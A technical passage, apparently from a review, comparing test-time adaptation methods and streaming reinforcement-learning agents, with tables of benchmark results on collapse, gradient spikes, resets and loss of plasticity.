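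Most tests use ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five levels of severity. Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, to one corruption at a time. At severity 5, Tent raised its accuracy from 18.0% to 42.6%. Much of this gain doesn't need gradients, since Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, reached 31.5% on the same corruptions just by recomputing the batch statistics.

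The method's weakness is that its loss doesn't depend on the correct labels. A model that gives class 107 a probability of 1 for every image has an entropy of 0 on each image, the lowest possible value. A perfect, fully confident classifier has the same loss.

A model with two classes shows how entropy minimisation can end up at the bad solution. Let z be the model's score for an image, so that the first class gets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z × p × (1 − p), which means that each step pushes a score further in the direction it already has. Suppose that 60% of the images score +1 and 40% score −1. The model is then 73% sure of every answer, and suppose that every answer is right. Adaptation can change only a bias b, which the model adds to all scores. The majority pushes b up harder than the minority pushes it down:

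| Bias b | Size of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.160 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.074 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 60% |

Once b passes 1, the model assigns every image to the first class. The gradient grows fourfold as the model approaches this state and then vanishes, although no image in the stream is unusual.

If the scores are instead +3 and −3, making the model 95% sure, b stops at about 0.4 and every answer stays right. The push on a score weakens once the score is more than about 1.5 from zero, so the majority pushes b less as b rises. Real networks adapt thousands of parameters, but the example is consistent with the experiments, in which adaptation tends to fail when the corruption is severe and the model is unsure.

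### One network at two severities

Niu and colleagues recorded the gradient spike in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. Group normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over groups of features within a single image, so the other images in the batch have no influence. They ran Tent on images with Gaussian noise, a random grain. At severity 3, the gradient norm stayed in a steady range and the model kept predicting many classes. At severity 5, the model began to collapse after about 120 batches, or 7,700 images. The gradient norm rose sharply, then fell almost to zero as the model came to predict a single class.

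The gradient is small at the end mainly because the loss has reached its minimum, whereas in the YouTube model the main cause was that units had got stuck where their activation function is flat. Some units may have died here too. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapt in the Wild*, an extension of the 2023 paper, that 32.7% of this network's final features were close to zero after Tent, up from 0.9% before.

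### Three conditions that break adaptation

Most published results for Tent came from convenient streams, with one corruption at a time, large batches and shuffled classes. Niu and colleagues changed each of these conditions in turn, at severities 3 and 5. The figures below are for severity 5.

- Mixed shifts: the stream shuffles images with all 15 corruptions together.
- Small batches: the images arrive one at a time.
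- Imbalanced labels: the images arrive sorted by class.

The ResNet-50 with batch normalisation failed in all three settings. Without adaptation it scored 18.0%. With Tent it scored 2.3% on mixed shifts, 2.1% on sorted classes and 0.1% on single images, which is what guessing would give. Larger batches helped with mixed shifts, but even with 1,024 images per batch, Tent reached only 16.4%, still below the score without adaptation.

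Networks that normalise each image separately did better. Niu and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses layer normalisation. Tent improved the transformer's accuracy when images arrived one at a time or sorted by class, but cut it by almost half under mixed shifts.

The averages cover results that varied widely between corruptions. With test images sorted by class, Tent raised the group-normalised network's accuracy from 28.4% to 49.4% on pixelated images but lowered it from 33.6% to 1.8% on fog. Severe corruption alone can also cause failure, without any of the three conditions. With shuffled classes and one corruption at a time, the same network averaged 30.6% unadapted and 25.1% with Tent.

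### How SAR works

Niu and colleagues blame collapse on noisy images that produce large gradients. Their remedy is SAR, short for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation. For each image it does the following:

1. It predicts the class and computes the entropy E.
2. If E is above 0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.76, it keeps the prediction but skips the update. A model that wavers evenly between 16 classes has about this entropy.
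3. Otherwise it computes the gradient g and moves the weights a distance of ρ = 0.05 uphill, to the point where the entropy should be highest nearby.
4. It computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient to them.
5. It updates a running average of the entropy (90% old value, 10% new). If the average falls below 0.2, it restores the original scales and shifts.

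Step 2 works because images with high entropy often have large gradients. Some confident predictions also produce large gradients, which step 2 doesn't remove, so steps 3 and 4 are meant to make the model less sensitive to them. To a first approximation, the entropy at the shifted weights is E + ρ‖g‖, so minimising it also penalises large gradients and steers the weights towards flatter parts of the loss surface.

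SAR also leaves the top layers frozen. Only about a quarter of the images lead to an update, so it runs almost as fast as Tent, taking 115 seconds on 50,000 images compared with Tent's 110.

Adding the parts one at a time gave these accuracies (in %):

| Condition | Network | No adaptation | Tent | + skipping images | + flat regions | + reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed shifts | ResNet, group norm | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
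| Mixed shifts | Transformer, layer norm | 29.9 | 16.5 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Single images | ResNet, group norm | 30.6 | 21.5 | 32.8 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
| Single images | Transformer, layer norm | 29.9 | 47.7 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Sorted classes | ResNet, group norm | 30.6 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Sorted classes | Transformer, layer norm | 29.9 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

Skipping images accounts for most of the gain on mixed shifts. The search for flat regions matters most in a few bad cases. On fog with sorted classes, for example, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 2.4% to 49.3%. The reset rarely happens, but it helps a lot when it does. With sorted classes, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost.

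The reset helps less on its own. Adding it to plain Tent on test data sorted by class raised the ResNet's accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the 30.6% it reached without adaptation.

### Why not just clip?

Niu and colleagues reject a fixed threshold for clipping the large gradients that may cause the collapse. Gradient norms differ widely between networks and between kinds of corruption, so a threshold that suits one case won't suit the next. A cut-off for entropy is much easier to choose because entropy always lies between 0 and ln C, where C is the number of classes.

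They tested this with the transformer on sorted classes with shot noise, another kind of grain. Its accuracy was 6.7% without adaptation, 1.4% with Tent and about 47% with SAR. Clipping the gradient norm at 0.1 kept the model from collapsing but hardly improved on no adaptation, and with clipping at 1.0 the model still collapsed. A value in between might work better, but finding it would require labelled data, which a deployed model of this kind doesn't have.

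The two-class example suggests a more basic reason. Every gradient in that example points towards collapse, so clipping only delays it. Clipping works well when a few bad updates interrupt an otherwise useful training signal, as with YouTube's clicks, but it can't correct a loss whose minimum is in the wrong place.

### The lean that comes first

In the 2025 extension, Niu and colleagues look for earlier signs of trouble inside the network. They average the features of a whole batch and feed the result to the classifier's last layer. If the features don't favour any class, the prediction for this average should be close to uniform. They call the shortfall from uniform "inequity". A second measure, "redundancy", is high when many features carry the same information.

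Both measures were worse at higher severities before any adaptation. On the noisy images at severity 5, inequity grew faster and faster early in adaptation, while redundancy stayed level until the collapse and then jumped. At severity 3, both remained stable. In most of the eight collapses the paper lists, Tent ended up predicting the class that the model already tended to predict before adaptation.

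The extended method, SAR², adds penalties on both measures to the SAR loss. A batch may contain few classes or a single image, so SAR² keeps a running average of the features for each class and computes the penalties from these averages. Across the three conditions, accuracy was between 43.3% and 53.8% for the ResNet with group normalisation and between 61.2% and 67.4% for the transformer. SAR² takes about twice as long to run as Tent.

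### Does the spike cause the collapse?

The main evidence that large gradients harm adaptation is that skipping images with high entropy helps. On Gaussian noise with images sorted by class, this step alone raised the group-normalised network's accuracy from about 3% to 34.5%. But the model also gets high-entropy images wrong most often, so skipping them removes both large gradients and updates based on wrong predictions.

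The evidence on the other side is stronger. In one experiment, Niu and colleagues tried to improve the network before the stream began. They took a few gradient steps on the two feature penalties, using random batches of the corrupted images, and then ran plain Tent on Gaussian noise with sorted classes:

| Preparatory steps | Tent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 16.3% |
| 6 | 33.5% |

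The unadapted network scored 17.9%. Six preparatory steps prevented the collapse, even though nobody removed noisy images or limited gradients. The condition of the model therefore matters at least as much as the images. Similarly, the batches that engineers skipped while training Google's language model caused no spike when fed in later. The preparatory steps may also have helped the network recognise the corrupted images, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model's condition.

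Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation made the weights grow steadily in every layer, but the weights exploded only after accuracy had collapsed. An alarm on weight size would therefore have given no useful warning in that run.

The gradient spike comes before the weights explode, at about the time the predictions start to converge. It probably speeds up a collapse that is already under way, since larger gradients move the model faster in the direction it is already going, so it is a late warning sign and only part of the cause. A cleaner test would rerun the same stream with only the images behind the spike removed.

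### Streams of 7.5 million images

Most of these experiments are short, but Press and colleagues built a benchmark whose streams each have 7.5 million images, ten times the usual length. Every image has two corruptions, one of which slowly fades from image to image while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They adjusted the mixture so that an unadapted ResNet-50 has the same accuracy throughout a stream, so if an adapting model's accuracy falls, harder images can't be the reason.

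They call it collapse whenever an adapting model does worse than the unadapted one, which is a broader use of the word than here. By that standard, all but one of the published methods collapsed. These are the average accuracies (in %) of some of them, all with batch normalisation:

| Method | Usual stream, 750,000 images | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
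| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA with resets (RDumb) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is entropy minimisation that skips uncertain images and images that resemble earlier ones. On the usual stream it looked like one of the best methods and showed no sign of failure, but on the medium long stream its accuracy fell to about 1%. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values, and it was the only published method that did not collapse on this network. It failed on a vision transformer, though, scoring 38.5% on the medium stream against 42.0% without adaptation, after leading 44.4% to 40.1% on the usual stream.

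RDumb, the method in the last row, restores ETA's original weights after every 1,000 batches. It beat or matched every other method. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because ETA learns quickly: it reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or a fifth of the interval between resets. On separate corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 batches (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but lower with resets every 125 (42.1%).

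SAR also weakens on longer runs. Niu and colleagues (2025) ran it through all 15 corruptions in a row, with images sorted by class and without restoring the original model between corruptions. The group-normalised ResNet averaged 27.4% accuracy, below the 30.6% it scores without adapting, and scored 0.9% on pixelated images. They report that SAR's reset fired only three times in all their experiments, so it probably missed this decline. SAR² averaged 49.3% on the same run.

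### Resets against more elaborate methods

Many newer methods use two copies of the model. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", and the teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's:

teacher_new = β × teacher_old + (1 − β) × student, usually with β = 0.999.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that averaging the student's weights into the teacher only delays the student's mistakes, though it is meant to filter them out. After 10,000 updates, the original weights make up less than 0.005% of the teacher, and the rest comes from students that learned from their own errors. They fix this by setting β to 1, so that the teacher never changes.

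They tested this on five long streams. Four repeat a standard sequence 20 times, and the fifth is the benchmark from Press and colleagues. Averaged over all five, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Method | Batches of 64 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 46.4 | 42.1 |
| Tent | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| SAR | 49.6 | 44.1 |
| EATA | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| RDumb | 53.3 | 46.2 |
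| AdaContrast, moving teacher | 38.2 | 26.0 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 50.4 | 48.8 |

AdaContrast is one of the methods that use a student and a teacher. Resets, which Press and colleagues had proposed three years earlier, gave the best average with batches of 64, but the frozen teacher and EATA did better with batches of 10. SAR is at a disadvantage here because its designers built it for networks without batch normalisation.

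Freezing the teacher can also make a model perform worse. CoTTA, another method of this type, scored highest on the repeated ImageNet-C stream at 52.8%, and freezing its teacher cut this to 35.4%. But with the same moving teacher, CoTTA scored 8.3% on the streams from Press and colleagues, half the unadapted model's score. With an even slower teacher (β = 0.9999), it beat the frozen version over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but was far behind after 100. A test that is too short can therefore favour the wrong method, and nobody knows in advance how long a deployed model will run.

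The step size is just as risky. Raising it tenfold cut CoTTA's accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 4.1%, but with a frozen teacher, accuracy fell only from 35.4% to 25.7%. Teams usually tune the step size by measuring accuracy, which they can't do on an unlabelled stream.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, which adjusts how fast the teacher model changes, beat periodic resets at every interval tried on four datasets. One reset schedule even restored the model exactly when the corruption changed, using information a real system wouldn't have. The comparison by Sójka and colleagues supports this result only in part. With batches of 64, PeTTA beat RDumb on small corrupted photographs, 83.7% to 81.1%, but lost on the long streams from Press and colleagues, 13.4% to 37.0%. The two teams also reset different methods,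 which matters because the benefit of a reset depends on how well the method learns afterwards. The PeTTA experiments reset a teacher-student method called RoTTA, while RDumb resets ETA, which recovers within a few hundred batches.

Periodic resets also rely on the original model still being worth returning to. That holds in nearly all these benchmarks because only the inputs drift. For example, a corrupted photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Under real drift, where the correct label for a given input changes, the original weights would be wrong too, and a model that learns from its own confidence couldn't detect the error.

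## Experiments on agents that learn from each interaction

A learning agent gets more feedback than a classifier that adapts to unlabelled images, because its environment rewards some actions and not others. But the reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so most agents also learn from their own predictions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents.

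At each step the agent observes a state s, acts, receives a reward r and observes the next state s′. Together these make up one transition. The agent keeps a value estimate V(s), its prediction of the total future reward from s. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a factor γ, usually 0.99. After each transition the agent can check its estimate against a slightly better informed one. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

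δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V(s) is 10, the reward is 1 and V(s′) is 12, then δ = 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.88, so V(s) was too low. The update moves the weights by η × δ × (gradient of V(s)).

This update credits only the latest state, although earlier states may have led to the reward. An eligibility trace z spreads the credit to those earlier states. The trace is a fading sum of past gradients, z = γλz_old + gradient of V(s), and it replaces the gradient in the update. The setting λ controls how fast the sum fades. Many agents are actor-critics, in which a critic network estimates values, an actor network chooses actions, and δ trains both.

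Most modern agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of up to a million or so past transitions, and train on random batches from it. A streaming agent uses each transition once and then discards it.

### Why single transitions are harder to learn from

The target r + γV(s′) depends on the weights that the update changes. For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts V(s) = w and V(s′) = 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct value of w is 0. With γ = 0.99 and a starting weight of 1, the error is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, so the update raises w, which raises the target more than the prediction. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates. A smaller step size only slows the growth, so staying within the stability limit of 2/η doesn't prevent the divergence.

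Experience of what follows s′ normally prevents this divergence. If the episode ends after s′ with no reward, the agent learns that 2w should be 0, which lowers w about four times as much as the first transition raises it. The model therefore diverges only if the agent learns from the first transition more than about four times as often as from the second. Many agents also compute their targets from an older copy of the weights, called a target network, which slows the feedback.

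Successive samples are also similar. A robot that spends a minute on one patch of floor produces thousands of nearly identical transitions, and the network may overfit to them. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, ran into this when they also trained streaming agents to predict their own future internal representations. Simply adding the loss for this second task made training unstable. They got it to work by removing the part of each of that loss's gradients that pointed in the same direction as the recent average gradient.

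Finally, a streaming agent learns from one sample at a time, so its updates carry the full noise of each sample, whereas averaging over a random batch of 256 examples cuts the noise in a gradient by a factor of 16. Eligibility traces add to the problem. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, a trace can grow to nearly five times the size of a single gradient if successive gradients point the same way. The agent then multiplies the trace by the TD error δ, which can also be large.

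### The stream barrier

Elsayed and colleagues call the resulting instability and failure to learn the "stream barrier". The September 2026 version of their paper measures it on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, most of which involve moving a body by its joints. They took DQN, PPO and SAC (an actor-critic method that normally relies on a large replay buffer) and cut each to a single stored transition. They also ran two classic streaming methods, Q-learning and a plain actor-critic. Each of these got the best of 30 settings for every task. A score of 0 means random play or worse, and 1 is the best average result that any method in the comparison reached on that task. The medians were:

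| Tasks | Method | Data kept | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | DQN | 1 transition | below 0.001 |
| Atari | Q-learning | none | 0.148 |
| Atari | DQN | 1 million transitions | 0.662 |
| Atari | Stream-SARSA | none | 0.975 |
| Control | Plain actor-critic | none | 0.003 |
| Control | SAC | 1 transition | 0.044 |
| Control | PPO | 1 transition | 0.072 |
| Control | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1 million or 2,048 transitions | 1.0 |
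| Control | Stream-RAC | none | 0.519 |

Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC belong to Stream-X, Elsayed and colleagues' family of methods, which uses one setting for all the Atari games and another for all the control tasks. On Atari, Stream-X did better than DQN with a full buffer. On the control tasks, it did much better than the other streaming methods, but methods with a full buffer outperformed it on more than half of them.

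The setup of the comparison mostly favors the older methods, since each was tuned separately for every task. The tuning was short, though. On the control tasks, it used three runs of 2 million steps per setting, while the final runs lasted 5 million steps, so a setting could work during tuning and fail later. Even with its best settings, the plain actor-critic had diverging runs on 35 of the 50 tasks.

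For the other methods, the scores don't distinguish divergence from slow learning, because a diverged run gets the score of random play. In the 2024 version of the paper, though, the plain actor-critic diverged even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹. At that step size, the feedback in the one-weight example would take far more than the 20 million steps of those runs to matter, so the raw updates must have become enormous. One possible cause is the actor, which draws each action from a bell curve. The gradient of the action's log-probability grows as the curve gets narrower.

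The barrier did not appear in the 2024 experiments on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, where Q-learning and the one-transition DQN both learned. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that these games are too easy to expose it.

### What Stream-X changes

Stream-X keeps the classic algorithms, including eligibility traces, and makes three changes around them:

- **The network.** Layer normalisation comes before every activation function. Before training, 95% of the weights start at zero, so that learning about one kind of input disturbs the others less.
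- **The signals.** The agent standardises each observation with a running mean and standard deviation, and divides each reward by a running measure of how much rewards vary.
- **The update.** A new optimiser limits how far any weight can move.

For each weight, the optimiser takes the planned increment u = δ × z and keeps a slowly decaying record v of the largest recent increment:

v = the larger of β × v_old and |u|, with β = 0.99995

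change in weight = η × u / (v + ε)

The record v includes the current increment u, so v is never smaller than |u| and no weight moves by more than η in one update. Adam does not guarantee this at its usual settings.

Suppose a weight's increments have been about 0.01 for a long time and one of 5 arrives. RMSProp, like Adam, divides by the root of a running average of squares, but it has no momentum. With a decay rate of 0.99, the new square gets a weight of 0.01, so the divisor becomes about √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5 and the step is ten times the normal size. With a decay rate of 0.999, the step can reach about 32 times the normal size. Under the new rule, the divisor v rises to 5 immediately, so the step stays at η.

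The drawback appears if the increments then go back to 0.01, because v is still close to 5 and the weight moves at 0.2% of its normal speed. v halves only about every 14,000 steps, so the weight needs about 124,000 steps to return to full speed, whereas RMSProp would need fewer than 1,000. One outlier can therefore stall a weight for a long time, even though every later gradient is normal. If the jump is instead the start of a lasting change and the increments stay near 5, the weight keeps moving at full speed. The rule thus handles real drift better than isolated errors, at least in this simple case.

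The running statistics for observations have a similar weakness. By default they weight every past observation equally, so after 10 million steps a change in the inputs takes millions more steps to show up fully in the mean. Elsayed and colleagues tried an average that forgets old data and saw very similar performance, but the difference is unlikely to appear on a benchmark where the units of the inputs never change.

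### The rule it replaced

Earlier versions of Stream-X, and most of the follow-up work, use a different optimiser called Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent, or ObGD. It tries to stop an update from pushing the error on the current sample past zero. Checking this exactly would take extra passes through the network, so ObGD uses a cautious estimate based on the sum of the absolute values in the trace, written ‖z‖₁:

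step size = η / max(1, η × κ × max(1, |δ|) × ‖z‖₁), with κ around 2 or 3

All the weights share this step size, which contains a sum that grows with the size of the network. If the limit is active and all d entries of the trace are equally large, each weight moves by at most 1/(κd). With κ = 2, that is 0.0005 for 1,000 weights and 0.0000005 for a million. The safeguard against explosions then makes the updates of a large network very small, so Elsayed and colleagues replaced it with a limit for each weight.

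They also fixed a problem with the initial weights. The older code set the same share of incoming weights to zero in every layer and rounded up. For an agent with ten inputs and a share of 95%, it set all ten weights into each unit of the first layer to zero, so that layer began with no connection to the observations, although its weights could still change.

### Fixing the change in the output

Even when each weight's change is limited, many small changes can add up to a large change in a prediction. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) instead decide how much the prediction should change and solve for the step size that achieves it.

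For a value estimate, the intended change is a fixed fraction μ of the error, so that V(s) should move by μδ. To a first approximation, an update with step size η changes V(s) by η × δ × ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of V(s). Setting the two equal gives

η = μ / ‖g‖²

This is normalised least mean squares applied to a deep network. With μ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the prediction should rise by 1. If the gradient has length 20, the step size is 0.5/400 = 0.00125 and the weight vector moves by 0.05. If the gradient has length 2, the step size is 0.125 and the weight vector moves by 0.5. The prediction rises by 1 in both cases. The full method follows the same principle, but adds eligibility traces and divides each entry by its usual size, as RMSProp does.

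The actor has no target value, so the method sets the size of the change in the log-probability of the chosen action. In the experiments, updates changed that probability by about 5% on average, but a single update can change it much more. The method cuts off errors at 20 times their usual size, and an error at that limit still gives an intended log-probability change of at least 1, which makes the action at least 2.7 times as likely.

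The approximation was accurate when Sharifnassab and colleagues switched off the traces and compared the actual change with the intended one on three control tasks. The middle 98% of value updates changed the prediction by 0.88 to 1.07 times the intended amount, and the range for the actor was 0.94 to 1.03. They also measured the size of the weight changes under the new step sizes. The 99th percentile was 2.6 times the average for the actor and 1.8 times for the critic. This is weak evidence about rare, extreme changes, because 50,000 of the 5 million updates in each run were above that percentile.

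One of the method's two known drawbacks is that it reweights the samples. States with small gradients get larger steps than they would under a fixed step size, which changes the solution that a network with limited capacity settles on. Sharifnassab and colleagues consider this mostly harmless for values, because a streaming agent is tracking a moving target anyway. It can be worse for the actor. Suppose action A has an advantage of 2 (it earns 2 more than the agent expected) and a squared gradient length of 4, while action B has an advantage of 1 and a squared length of 1. After normalisation, A counts for 0.5 and B for 1, so the update favours the worse action.

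They measured how far this turned the actor's average update from its usual direction, using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction and 0 means a right angle. The median was 0.96 on a simulated humanoid but only 0.63 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. For 1% of the states on Ant, the similarity was below −0.26, so the average update pointed partly opposite to its usual direction. The agent still learned to walk well, but the bias may be limiting its performance.

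The other drawback is that an update can distort predictions for other states. In the example above, the update at the flat state moved the weights ten times as far as the update at the steep one. If another state has a gradient of length 20 in the same direction, its prediction changes by 10 when the flat state's prediction changes by the intended 1. Sharifnassab and colleagues tried a safeguard that keeps the divisor from falling far below its usual value. In this example it would cut the change at the other state to 1, but also cut the change at the flat state to 0.1. It didn't improve results on their benchmarks, so they left it out.

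### What each part contributes

Sharifnassab and colleagues removed one part of Stream-X at a time, both from their own agent and from Stream-AC, the actor-critic version of Stream-X with ObGD. These are the average returns (total reward per episode) over 30 runs:

| Part removed | Ant, intentional | Ant, Stream-AC | Humanoid, intentional | Humanoid, Stream-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,513 | 4,898 | 6,227 | 4,920 |
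| Sparse starting weights | 3,818 | 2,039 | 2,503 | 610 |
| Reward scaling | 5,423 | 558 | 5,534 | 1,011 |
| Observation scaling | 4,509 | 3,604 | 718 | 382 |
| Layer normalisation | 2,323 | 2,541 | 2,776 | 651 |

Without reward scaling, Stream-AC lost most of its performance, while the intentional agent lost little. ObGD probably depends on reward scaling because its formula compares the error with the fixed number 1. If rewards are large, nearly every error exceeds 1 and ObGD shrinks them all to about the same size. The intentional agent measures errors against their own running average, so the units of the reward don't matter. Both agents needed observation scaling on the humanoid.

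The optimiser matters most. In the 2024 experiments, replacing ObGD with a well-tuned Adam stopped the agent from improving at all, even with the other components in place. Sharifnassab and colleagues also trained agents with plain RMSProp, trying five step sizes from 0.1 down to 0.00001, and scored −250 on Ant and 350 on the humanoid. Dividing the update by its own squared length made both results worse. Dividing by the sensitivity of the output helped, but a general rule that only normalises the gradient's size doesn't do that.

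A single setting still doesn't suit every task. In a task where a simulated finger turns an object, the intentional agent was unstable in many runs, and cutting both of its scales to a fifth improved it substantially. A team running a live agent would have to notice such instability.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) presents QRC(λ), a method that corrects for the way each update shifts its own target. QRC(λ) beat both Stream-Q with ObGD and ordinary Q-learning with traces on all five MinAtar games. Even plain methods learn on MinAtar, so the result is better evidence about learning speed than about divergence.

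### Changing friction and a real robot

For the 2026 version, Elsayed and colleagues built a benchmark that, unlike most, changes during a run. The floor under the simulated Ant switches between high friction (a coefficient of 2.0) and very low friction (0.02) every 2 million steps. They ran each method 60 times for 20 million steps. Stream-AC recovered after the switches and kept improving each time a friction level returned. SAC did not do this with any buffer size from one transition to a million. Smaller buffers helped SAC, but not consistently.

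A large buffer leaves an agent training on outdated data after the floor changes. Right after a switch, all million stored transitions come from the old floor, and half of them still do 500,000 steps later. With only one stored transition, SAC loses the buffer's protection against unstable updates and runs into the stream barrier. No buffer size in between solved both problems.

Stream-AC also learned on a physical robot. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes the machine, a real counterpart of the simulated Ant designed for researchers with little experience of robots. The robot had to follow a heading using its joint sensors, a motion sensor and a camera. Two design choices made this safer. A large image model with fixed weights turned each camera picture into 384 numbers, and only a small layer after it and the actor and critic learned online. The actor and critic each had two hidden layers of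 512 units. The software also mapped every action to within 30 degrees of movement at the hips and 20 at the knees, so the network couldn't command a joint beyond those limits whatever happened to its weights.

Some devices have too little memory for a replay buffer. Elsayed and colleagues used a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory to train a 4,539-weight network to play Pong. Everything the learner had to store took up about 70 KB, whereas a replay buffer holding a million of the game's small frames would take about 1 GB.

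Most of these results are for tasks where the agent can observe everything that matters at each moment. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) addresses this limitation with agents that use a recurrent network as memory.

### Pretrained robots that have to adapt

A deployed robot would rarely learn from scratch. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) started with working policies in simulation. They trained a four-legged robot to walk to a goal with ordinary batch PPO, then let it learn from single transitions for 500,000 steps while nothing changed. Next, a leg suddenly stopped responding, the goals moved to the side, or the floor became slippery, and the robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt. Every 10,000 steps they froze the weights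 and tested the robot on 50 episodes.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The first number comes from the best test of the run, and the second is the mean of all tests after the change. AdaptiveObGD is ObGD with an Adam-like scaling for each weight.

| Method | Broken leg | Shifted goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Batch PPO, no warm-up period | 49 / 16 | 9 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
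| Streaming, Adam | 19 / 8 | 11 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| Streaming, ObGD | 94 / 64 | 81 / 31 | 42 / 11 |
| Streaming, AdaptiveObGD | 97 / 75 | 66 / 18 | 37 / 10 |
| Streaming, AdaptiveObGD and layer normalisation | 86 / 54 | 85 / 44 | 68 / 28 |

The streaming agents with bounded updates adapted far better than the rest. Vitchutripop and colleagues tuned Adam until it survived the 500,000 quiet steps without a severe collapse, but with those settings it could hardly adapt. Batch PPO did better when they skipped the quiet period, which let them choose a larger step size.

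The best-test figures overstate how well every method performs. A run has 150 tests, and a robot with a constant 70% success rate would score about 85% on its luckiest one. A robot in use has only its latest weights, so the means are the better guide, and they are much lower. On the broken-leg task, ObGD's success rate also changed by an average of 12 points from one test to the next, compared with 7 for AdaptiveObGD. With 50 episodes per test, chance alone would produce changes of about 7 points. The slippery-floor results need some caution too, because the paper gives the new friction coefficient as −1.8. A negative coefficient has no physical meaning, and it isn't clear what the simulator did with it.

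Results were worse on tasks that involve handling objects. With the settings from the walking task, every policy tended to diverge quickly during the quiet period, when the task was still the one it had been trained on. The switch to learning from single transitions was enough to make the policies diverge. Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune κ extensively for each method, and even then ObGD occasionally collapsed.

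After this tuning, a robot arm had to push a cube to a goal that had moved sideways. All the methods recovered at first, and the best reached 78%, but they then slowly declined to around 20%, although nothing else in the task had changed. In the hardest task, a humanoid with several impaired joints had to carry a box from one table to another. The best method averaged 12%, compared with 8% for the policy without further learning.

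These experiments used the older optimisers, so they don't show whether the per-weight limit in the newest version of Stream-X would have prevented the divergence or the decline. They also measured success rates, not losses or gradient norms. The arm's slow decline could have come from oversized updates, a network that had become less able to learn, or stable updates towards a worse policy.

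## Long-run experiments: networks that gradually stop learning

Loss of plasticity can develop without any spike in the loss or the gradients, and it is one possible reason for the robot arm's slow decline. Detecting it takes long experiments. Researchers usually train a single network on hundreds or thousands of equally difficult tasks in sequence, without restarting it. If the network scores lower on task 1,000 than on task 1, it has become worse at learning. When the tasks can't be made equally difficult, researchers compare the network with a freshly initialised one trained on the same data.

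### The founding experiments

Papers in psychology journals described the effect around 2000, before deep learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it systematically in modern networks.

In their main test, Continual ImageNet, a network learns to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moves on to another pair. It trained on each task's 1,200 images 250 times, making 3,000 updates per task. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, after six million updates, its accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear model or lower, whatever the step size.

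Another test, Online Permuted MNIST, is closer to a live data stream. Each task shuffles the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits into a new order. The network trained on the images one at a time, each only once, with no signal when the order changed. Over 800 tasks, its accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily, so a much shorter trial would have shown only the improvement.

Skip connections and batch normalisation didn't prevent the loss of learning ability. An 18-layer network that used both methods learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five new ones at a time. It was more accurate than networks retrained from scratch for up to 40 kinds, but with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

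A network can gradually stop learning even when its task doesn't change. A PPO agent controlling a simulated ant on a floor with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps, which is where such experiments usually stop, and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this partly to forgetting, since the agent lost a way of walking it had already found, but it also couldn't learn to walk well again.

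### Units that get no gradient

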